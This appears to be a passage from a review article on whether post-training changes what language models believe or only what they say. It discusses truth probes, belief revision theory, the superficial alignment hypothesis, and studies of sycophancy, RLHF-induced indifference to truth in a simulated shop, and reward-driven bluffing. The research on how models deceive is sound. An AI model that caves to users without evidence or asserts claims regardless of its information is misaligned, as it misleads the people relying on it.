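# Does post-training change what a language model believes? Surface behaviour, belief revision and metacognitive architectures

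## What it means for a language model to hold and revise a belief

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to make it helpful, honest and safe. This further training, called post-training, changes what a model says, but researchers disagree about whether it also changes what the model takes to be true. The question matters in practice because a model that has stopped stating an error may still act on it.

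*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented exchange. A user asks for the capital of the UK, and the model answers London. The user objects that this is completely false, and the model apologises, agrees and names Edinburgh instead. Real models seldom replace their answers like this. When Alnasser and colleagues put 2,310 scripted challenges to each of 14 models, the models swapped their original claim for a new one in 1.5% of replies and dropped it without a replacement in about 15%. An apology is also weak evidence that a model has abandoned its claim. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim.

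We can't tell from the transcript whether the model in the exchange came to believe that Edinburgh is the capital or only changed what it said. An obvious next step is to ask again under other conditions, as Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) did in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They took factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, pressed a false answer on it for up to four turns, and saved the conversation at the point where the model switched to the false answer. They then asked the question again from that point, with different amounts of the conversation left in view. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, had 46 such cases. It gave the right answer in 16 of them with the whole argument in view, and in 42 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement in view. Some models returned to the right answer even with the whole conversation in view. A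 DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so in all 62 of its cases when asked again straight away.

So the right answer had mostly not been lost. Whether the model still believed it is a separate question, and Dutta and colleagues say that they did not examine how the model stores knowledge. Answering that question requires some account of what training does to a model and what counts as a belief.

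### What each stage of training rewards

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Formally, the procedure minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the training text, which rewards the model for matching what people wrote. Knowing facts often helps with that, but the model is rewarded just as much for continuing a flat-earth pamphlet as its author would.

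Supervised fine-tuning applies the same training objective to a much smaller set of example conversations, in which a person or another model has written the kind of reply the developers want. It rewards the model for producing similar replies. If the examples are accurate, this rewards accuracy along with tone and format, though the objective has no separate term for accuracy.

In preference optimisation, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and human raters, or a model that stands in for them, pick the better ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a second network to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, typically such that answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring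 answers, which rewards it for winning approval. Herrmann and Levinstein write that models "get better at telling users what they want to hear". Approval and truth go together when raters can spot a falsehood, but if they can't, or if they enjoy being agreed with, the model may learn sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's view or objection without a good reason.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and gets a reward if its final answer matches a known solution or its code passes the tests. This reward tracks correctness much more closely than a rater's approval does. But it covers only questions that a program can check, and in its basic form it depends only on the final result, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

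Each of these procedures makes some outputs more likely, and none is defined in terms of belief. The outputs could change because the model's picture of the world has changed or because the way it tends to report that picture has changed.

### Belief as a role

Many philosophers define belief by what it does. A common starting point is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat a system as if it were a rational agent and see whether that helps to predict its behaviour. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) recalls Dennett's claim that even a thermostat has beliefs, since a belief need only be a state that carries information. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a stricter variant, which adds background conditions to handle cases like the thermostat.

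A purely verbal criterion has the opposite problem, because it ties belief too closely to what a model says. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes such a criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model that believes P consistently outputs P, or text that fits with P, when asked directly. If this were the only criterion, a model trained always to deny P could not still believe it, so the definition alone would determine whether post-training had changed the belief.

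Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the predictive idea into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For every case they put 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They then fitted a single number z between 0 and 1 to each case, the supposed degree of belief, and required the chance of a "yes" decision to rise with it:

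logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0.

If a model has no settled view of a case, one number can't reproduce its answers to 16 prompts. For the most capable models, one number, z, reproduced them rather well. Predictions from z put pairs of unseen answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. This is decent evidence that capable models have something belief-like about particular cases, but it can't rule out pretence, because a model that told the same lie in all 16 answers would produce the same result.

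That gap is a reason to examine the model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief. It should be accurate on plain questions that the model ought to be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite verdicts and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its verdict. It should be uniform, working the same way for different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. And the model should use it in producing its output. One earlier method of reading beliefs from a model's internals falls short of these standards. It scored above 80% on common facts but only between 40 and 60% once the test included sentences with "not".

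A workable definition of a belief is a state of the model that represents a claim as true and guides its answers, inferences and actions across many situations. An assertion is whatever the model says, whether or not it believes it. If the model that said "Edinburgh" is then asked to plan a visit to the capital and books the user a train to London, it asserted that Edinburgh was the capital without coming to believe it.

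### The sceptic's reply

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model has no beliefs to change. When asked what lies south of Rwanda, it predicts which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow a certain string is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan adds that fine-tuning does not change this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that a model's answers are, strictly, assertions. They argue that a word such as "bat" gets a definite meaning on an occasion from what the speaker intends, and that language models have no such intentions.

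Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from prediction rests on a confusion between a system's goal and its means. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time because doing so helps them reproduce. Prediction could likewise favour a model that tracks the truth. Shanahan had considered and rejected a version of this reply, arguing that the internal mechanisms of a bare model, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth because the model has nothing outside its text to check against. Experiments can at least partly test this claim about internal mechanisms.

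The dispute has also narrowed. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that his criticism was aimed at careless use of the word "belief", not at the metaphysics of belief, and that the word fits better as systems gain senses and ways to act. Current models, which routinely look things up and run code, have moved some way in that direction. A reader who still dislikes the word can substitute "state that plays the role of a belief" without making any of the experiments less interesting.

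### Facts, oneself and values

Beliefs about facts, such as which city is a country's capital, are the easiest to study because researchers can check them. A model may also have beliefs about itself, such as that it is an AI system, that it can read images, or that it is unsure of an answer. Post-training complicates these beliefs because it changes the model they describe. If a model comes to represent itself as an assistant after its developers have made it one, its belief has changed because the model changed, not because it corrected an error.

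Values differ from beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective. That standard doesn't apply to a disposition to refuse requests for weapon designs. Post-training could change a model's values thoroughly without changing its beliefs about the world, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

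### Reading truth from activations

How would anyone find a belief about a fact inside a network? Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a method that needs little more than averaging. They feed the model a simple statement, such as one that places Chicago in Canada. As the model processes it, each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation. They record the activation x at the closing full stop in a middle layer, where earlier tests suggested that the model gathers information about the whole sentence. After many statements they average the activations for the true ones (μ⁺) and for the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract:

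θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result is a direction, θ, that points from "false" towards "true". To classify a new statement, the classifier computes p(x) = σ(θ · x), where x is the statement's activation vector after subtracting the mean activation. It labels the statement "true" if p(x) is above one half. Researchers call this kind of classifier a linear probe.

Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to test whether θ merely picks out likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated city statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some data of this sort, while probes trained on truth generalised well between topics in the larger models. This is evidence against the claim that nothing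 in a bare model could be sensitive to truth.

They also checked whether the model uses the direction. They took θ from statements about cities and added it to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, as it judged false statements about Spanish words. The model's verdicts moved 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements. Subtracting θ from true statements moved the verdicts 90% of the way to those for false ones. The statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so θ could represent either what is true or what is commonly believed. This is one reason researchers still disagree about what a probe can prove.

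### What revising a belief requires

The standard theory of belief revision goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give it the name AGM. Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Belief Revision*, restate its eight postulates. Let K be everything an agent believes, including whatever follows logically. Let φ be a new sentence and K ∗ φ the agent's beliefs after learning it. Cl stands for "everything that follows from". The core comes to three requirements:

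- Success: φ ∈ K ∗ φ. The agent believes what it has just learned.
- Consistency: K ∗ φ contains a contradiction only if φ is itself contradictory.
- Minimal change: if ¬φ ∉ K, then K ∗ φ = Cl(K ∪ {φ}). When the news doesn't clash with the old beliefs, the agent adds it, draws the consequences and gives up nothing.

The interesting cases are clashes. Suppose an agent believes these two sentences:

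- p: The bridge opened in 1890.
- q: Its designer attended the opening.

It then learns a third:

- φ: The designer died in 1885.

The designer could not have attended a ceremony after dying, so φ rules out holding both p and q. Success requires the agent to accept φ, and consistency then requires it to give up p, q or both. Logic alone does not determine which. If the agent trusts the date more than the story about the ceremony, it keeps p and drops q. If it has the guest book with the designer's signature, it may keep q and conclude that the bridge opened earlier. If the two beliefs are equally firm, it may end up sure only that at least one of them holds. Friedman and Halpern stress that a list of beliefs is not enough to make this choice; the agent also needs some ranking of how firmly it holds each one.

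AGM's success postulate, which requires an agent to believe whatever it has just learned, is open to question. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who thinks that heavy things fall faster, drops two books from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial may not persuade her, and arguably shouldn't. Similarly, in the London exchange, a model that treated the user's objection as something it had learned would satisfy AGM by dropping London. Its mistake would be treating a bare denial as evidence about the world. Revision in the sense used here therefore requires more than satisfying the postulates. The agent must give up a belief because of evidence, along with whatever depended on that belief.

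Beliefs about oneself are also a problem for the theory. Suppose an agent correctly believes "I do not believe p" and then learns p. The new information contradicts none of its old beliefs, so under minimal change it keeps them all, including "I do not believe p", which is now false. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* distinguishes revision, in which an agent decides which beliefs to discard, from belief update, in which it decides what must have changed in the world to produce the new observation. After post-training, a model's new beliefs about itself often look more like the result of update.

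### Weights and conversations

Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's beliefs could change in either its weights or its context. Training changes the weights, which affects every later conversation. During a conversation, only the context changes, meaning the text the model is currently processing, so a standard model carries nothing over to the next conversation.

The switch from London to Edinburgh is a change in context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) shows that such changes can persist while the text remains. A user repeatedly advocated a wrong answer to seven open models on two multiple-choice tests, giving 14 model-test pairs. Afterwards, the user retracted the claim, a system message told the model to disregard it, or the model had to verify its own answer. Each of these repairs restored normal behaviour in only two or three pairs, while deleting the pressuring text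 from the context restored it in all 14. The design of these systems almost guarantees the success of deletion, since frozen weights and nearly the same text should give nearly the same answers, so the failure of plain instructions is more informative.

A model's context can also determine views that its weights do not. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which stretch of reasoning the model had followed. What a model believes may therefore differ between its weights and a particular conversation.

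Changes in the weights fit the AGM account less neatly. A document that states a claim at least resembles testimony, but a rater's preference for an answer is no evidence that the answer is true, and no step in training corresponds to learning φ and weighing it against K. Researchers can still test whether the model also revised what follows from the claim. If a model learns to deny a claim but still relies on it in its plans and inferences, it still holds the belief and only what it asserts has changed.

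Some proposed remedies depend on metacognition, which combines monitoring (judging how one's own thinking is going) with control (acting on that judgement). In the London exchange, monitoring would detect that the objection came with no evidence, and control would leave the answer unchanged.

Some researchers hold that post-training changes what a model says but not what it believes. Others hold that training can change the beliefs themselves, and they measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim generalises, withstands challenge and resembles ordinary knowledge inside the model. Still others think that post-training selects a character with its own beliefs. Proposals for correcting errors also differ. Some add a separate layer for monitoring and control, some keep an explicit record of beliefs and the reasons for them, and some train the model to monitor itself.

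## The view that post-training changes what a model says but not what it believes

According to this view, a model gets nearly all its beliefs from pre-training, and post-training only affects which of them it expresses and in what tone. A model that stopped stating an error would therefore usually still believe it. The view grew out of a broader claim about how post-training affects knowledge and skills in general.

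### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a fairly small set of examples should turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

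To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 65%. The model could hold a coherent conversation even though the 1,000 examples included none.

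All of these systems are long out of date. Even in 2023 the evidence was rather weak, because it depended on which answers people liked, and people can like a wrong answer.

### Measuring how little has to be added

"Knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" are vague enough that both sides could claim the same results. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. A task T is a range of inputs plus a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

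C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Take school mathematics problems, with a target of 90% correct. A program written from scratch would have to handle English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program consult a pre-trained model with weights θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

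The difference between the two numbers is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that the second number is small for many hard tasks of practical interest.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a prompt, compressed fine-tuning examples, or a small set of extra weights. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That program takes up 545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph, whereas the model's weights take up some 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

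Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, reached 58.4% on the same problems, but only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training it reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. On this account, post-training makes strong performance reachable with a much shorter program. They acknowledge that part of the effect may arise because the post-training data included the training problems from GSM8K.

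### The objection that post-training adds ability

A rise from 58.4% to 82.8% doesn't look superficial. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx had already raised this objection in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly following a power law. In mathematics and multi-step questions, a hundred examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but reasoning errors continued to fall well beyond that point.

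Their most telling comparison used LIMA's own 1,000 training examples. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on them, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics problems. But when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained one in 0.24%. The judge was evidently rewarding style. This weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, which came from similar comparisons.

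Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their critics read the hypothesis as saying that a few examples should exhaust what a model can do. The new definition concerns a chosen level of performance. Olmo 3 32B reaches 78.4% with a program the size of a single image file, and going much further may take far more information. This reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because if further gains do take far more information, then training that achieves them has added something substantial. The new definition also sets no fixed threshold for a "short" program or "high" performance, so the hypothesis has become a matter of degree.

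In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted as superficial only what a pre-trained model can do after changes to its final output layer. They found that fine-tuning for mathematics went beyond this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to restrict "superficial" to knowledge that such a simple change can bring out.

### Why abilities don't settle the matter

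Even if the hypothesis is entirely correct and post-training adds very little information, it could still change beliefs, because a belief can be stated in very little information. The sentence "The capital of the UK is Edinburgh." has 35 characters, or 280 bits without compression, which is a small fraction of the size of the program that taught Olmo 3 to do arithmetic. A few thousand bits are enough to encode many false beliefs.

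A model can also gain an ability, perhaps a large one, without changing any of its beliefs. For example, it could learn to carry out long calculations more reliably. We could therefore resolve the dispute over superficial alignment, in either direction, without learning whether a model that has learned to deny a claim still believes it.

One experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues comes close to testing belief. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cut-off, such as Miley Cyrus having the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They fine-tuned the model to answer a direct question about each event, then asked a question that needed one more step of reasoning, such as who that artist's father is. A version already post-trained on multi-step questions answered 55% of these indirect questions correctly, up from 27% before the fine-tuning. The base model answered 37%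 correctly after the same fine-tuning.

Part of believing a new fact is using it in inferences the model wasn't trained to make, so the claim that post-training can never give a model a new belief is probably false. A more defensible version of the view is that the usual kinds of post-training, which reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, don't change what a model already believes. The news events mostly filled gaps in the model's knowledge and gave it little to revise.

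### Dispositions without deliberation

Safety training offers some support for this narrower version. A base model given the title of a manual for making a biological weapon may write the manual, and accurately if the information was in its training data. After post-training the model refuses, but users can often get the information out with a cleverly written prompt, so the model still has the knowledge.

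Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that post-training does not give models the capacity to weigh conflicting norms. Developers train models to follow several norms, mainly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and many successful attacks exploit conflicts between them, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as one that a helpful assistant ought to accept. People sometimes fall for similar tricks by con artists, but they can also stop and consider which norm matters more in the situation. On Millière's account, post-training rewards safe responses to particular kinds of prompt, and so instils "shallow behavioral dispositions" that a prompt of another kind can get around. In Millière's assessment, the reasoning models available in 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering, had not solved this.

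The argument is about norms, and Millière describes alignment in terms of behaviour to avoid saying whether models have beliefs or values at all. It bears on belief only by analogy. If refusal is a habit that leaves a model's knowledge unchanged, other trained responses may be habits of the same kind. One weakness of this analogy is that a model that declines to explain how to make a weapon has not denied that a method exists. Successful attacks therefore show that models retain knowledge that post-training taught them to withhold, which is less surprising than retaining a belief that post-training taught them to contradict.

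### Comparing models before and after

Researchers can also look for the unchanged knowledge directly. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

The researchers first looked at where a model stores facts. They ran the model on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If this pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that position carried relevant information. They repeated this at every position and averaged the results over many pairs of statements to produce a map. The maps for base Llama and Meta's own post-trained version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The result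 was almost the same for a version with supervised fine-tuning only, even on facts taken from its fine-tuning data.

These figures slightly overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them. More importantly, a map shows where a model processes facts of a certain kind, and it would probably look much the same even if training had changed some of those facts.

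They next computed the truth direction in the base and post-trained models, using Marks and Tegmark's method, and found the two directions very similar. A linear probe built on base Llama also worked on the post-trained model. It classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for a probe built on the post-trained model itself, and the two probes' accuracies differed by at most 3.8 percentage points on five other sets of statements. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also shifted the post-trained model's verdicts about as well as the post-trained model's own direction did.

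The results for refusal were different. The post-trained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own "refusal direction" from its activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction cut it only to 95%. So post-training had created a new mechanism for refusing requests but left the model's representation of true and false largely unchanged, as one would expect if post-training mainly changes conduct.

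It does not show that beliefs stay the same, however. If training convinced a model that Edinburgh is the capital of the UK, that statement could move from the false end of the truth direction to the true end without changing the direction itself, and the old probe would still work for everything else. Du and colleagues tested plain statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols, which nobody had trained the models to deny. They also found that activations from the base model nearly always worked when patched into the post-trained model but that the reverse often failed, so post-training had evidently added some new ways of representing facts.

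### Claims that stop tracking the information

A better test would give the model a reason to say something other than what it has grounds to believe. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated shop. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. An assistant helps a customer who wants a certain feature, such as 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant has information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it lacks the feature, or no information either way. RLHF then trained the assistant for immediate customer satisfaction. A separate language model classified what the assistant claimed about the feature in 3,600 scenarios.

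For Llama 3 8B, the results were as follows, with each row adding up to 100% before training and 100% after it:

| Assistant's information | Claims it has the feature (before → after RLHF) | Says it is unknown (before → after) | Claims it lacks the feature (before → after) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not stated | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
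| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Liang and colleagues summarised each set of results with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated. It is 0 if the claims have nothing to do with the information and 1 if the information completely determines the claim. The formula is

V = √( χ² / (n(m − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

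Here n is the number of cases and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. "Expected" means the counts we would see if the assistant ignored its information. Before RLHF, it claimed the feature in 40.1% of all cases, so an assistant that ignored its information would claim it in 40.1% of cases in every row. If we count each row as 100 cases, χ² is about 199, and V = √(199/600) ≈ 0.58. After RLHF, χ² is about 43, and V ≈ 0.27. The published values are 0.575 and 0.269.

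The model was given the same information both times. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it. To support this, they asked the model about the feature again as a multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave each option as its belief. They then defined a "Bullshit Index" as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this probability and what the model claimed. The index is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs or consistently invert them, as a consistent liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

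Liang and colleagues found that the models' sales talk differed from their multiple-choice answers, but both are outputs. It is reasonable to suspect that the multiple-choice answers are closer to what the models believe, since training rewarded satisfying customers, not answering exams. Only evidence from inside the models could properly support that assumption. The information was also in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the models reported what they had just read, not whether they kept a belief stored in their weights. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and were trained on a reward that encouraged flattering the product, the same incentive often blamed for sycophancy.

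### When bluffing pays

In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov supplied some of this internal evidence and also worked out when training should be expected to make a model dishonest. They studied reinforcement learning on checked answers, in cases where the checker can confirm only one of two possible verdicts.

A model might be asked to say whether a computer program is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, which a checker can verify by running the program. If it answers CORRECT, testing can't confirm the answer, because a program may pass every test and still contain a bug. The reward is r for a counterexample that works, zero for one that doesn't, and b for the answer CORRECT, given without verification. On a buggy program, answering CORRECT is therefore a bluff that always gets b, while attempting a counterexample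 gets pr on average, where p is the model's success rate.

The training algorithm, known as GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that k of the n answers in a group bluff and the other n − k attempt a counterexample. The expected average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from what each kind of answer can expect to earn gives the advantage of each:

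- bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)
- attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b)

In any group that contains both kinds of answer, the attempts have the advantage if pr is greater than b, and the bluffs have it if pr is smaller. The mix affects only the size of the push. So honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1.

If p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.5, the ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. In a group of eight responses split evenly between attempts and bluffs, the average reward is 0.6. Attempts score 0.1 above it and bluffs 0.1 below, so training favours honesty. If b rises to 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and the average reward rises to 0.75. Bluffs now score 0.05 above the average, so training favours bluffing. The model is equally good at finding bugs in both cases, and only the reward for the uncheckable answer differs.

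### The pull of the correct programs

This comparison leaves out programs that are correct. Training reinforces the answer CORRECT on those programs, as it should. But because the model uses the same word for both kinds of program, this training also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct.

To include this effect, let h be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. A group can shift this probability only if it contains both verdicts, so its expected push is proportional to h(1 − h), multiplied by the difference in expected pay. That difference is pr − b on a buggy program. On a correct program it is −b, because BUGGY earns nothing there and CORRECT earns b. Let W_t be the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and W_o the sum over the correct ones. Let s be the coupling, meaning how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative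 to an update on another buggy program. The net push towards honesty on buggy programs is then proportional to

W_t(p̃r − b) − s·W_o·b,

where p̃ is the success rate with extra weight on the programs about which the model is still undecided. Dividing by W_t·b gives the full condition:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s·W_o/W_t.

In other tasks, the margin c for the right answer on the remaining items may differ from b, in which case κ is multiplied by c/b. The derivation treats each training step as small and replaces the couplings between individual programs with averages, so it gives the direction of a step but not the whole course of training.

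In the two code models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained, κ started at about 1. If we take p̃ as 0.7, honesty rises from the first step only if 0.7/b is above 2, which requires b below 0.35. Our case with b = 0.5 and a ratio of 1.4 fails this test, although it passes the simple one. But κ shrinks during training, because as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, h(1 − h) falls towards zero on them and they stop affecting honesty. With b = 0.5, honesty should therefore fall and then recover, provided the model hasn't stopped attempting counterexamples by then.

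With b = 0.8, bluffing has the advantage at the start. But a checker rewards only counterexamples that work, so the model gets better at finding them and its success rate, p, rises. The title refers to the race between this rise and the decline in attempts. Honesty can recover if p passes 0.8 while attempts are still reasonably common.

### Which runs collapsed

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on three tasks. The first was the code task, with bugs they inserted themselves. The second used Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists some facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion follows from them. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A checker could verify both answers, but Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for DERIVABLE without a valid proof, so that this answer would have the same role as CORRECT.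 The third task was school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know", which was the safe answer.

A run counted as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant test items, and as surviving if it ended up giving it on at least 60%. Runs in between counted as undecided. "Sharpened" models had first gone through a round of training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists.

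| Task and starting model | p before training | Collapse: nearest pr/b with no survivors | Survival: nearest pr/b with no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two-level, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three-level, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
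| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. This is a good result for a rule with no adjustable constants, though several of the gaps between collapse and survival are wide. The dip also appeared. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder went from calling 66% of buggy programs buggy to calling none buggy, and had recovered to only 39% when training stopped. At a ratio of 3, it made the opposite error more often, calling only 45% of correct programs correct, down from 80% before training.

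A control experiment supports the idea of a race. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but it didn't rise as the model got better. At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level Datalog task, all four runs with the checker fell and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or below. A run can win the race only in a narrow band of ratios, about 0.92 to 0.95 on this task, so our example with b = 0.8 and a ratio of 0.875 would probably collapse.

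The mathematics runs clearly show the gap between what the model can solve and what it asserts. When the penalty for wrong answers was heavy enough, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

### A truth probe on a model that bluffs

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the collapsed models still represented which conclusions followed, even though their answers no longer showed it. They fitted a linear probe to the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning, to separate derivable problems from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had later collapsed and were answering DERIVABLE to almost everything. Freezing the probe matters because one fitted afterwards might pick up a distinction that the training had created. Given one derivable and one underivable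 problem drawn at random, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the view. The reward had led the models to make claims regardless of whether they were true, but their activations still separated the true cases from the false ones along the same direction as before. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar finding in models that had become worse at saying "I don't know" after supervised fine-tuning. Those models' activations still distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

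However, the scores of the underivable problems had all drifted upwards. With its original cutoff, the probe now labelled between 55% and 98% of them derivable, just as the model did, even though the collapsed models still ranked the problems correctly. The ranking can be read as evidence that the models were bluffing, and the shift past the cutoff as evidence that their beliefs had changed, at least in part. The recoveries favour the bluffing interpretation. One run at a ratio of 0.95 was down to 6% honest at step 80 and back up to 81% by step 120, which is quick if the model had to relearn the distinction from nothing. Still, a belief has to guide inferences and actions, and nobody tested whether the collapsed models used the distinction for anything.

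The setting was also about as favourable to the view as possible. The reward depended on a particular word, whatever the facts were, and gave the model no evidence that an underivable conclusion followed. The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and were trained for at most 200 steps. Every code run used a single random seed. The probe result comes from one artificial logic task, and Bottman and Oblomkov note that the threshold is untested on larger models and open-ended questions.

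## The view that training can change what a model believes

The reward that pushed Bottman and Oblomkov's models into bluffing gave them no reason to think their answers were true. Other researchers have tried to convince a model of something false, then checked whether it treats the falsehood like anything else it knows. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest version of this experiment, which used 24 false claims and assessed the belief depth of each with three kinds of test.

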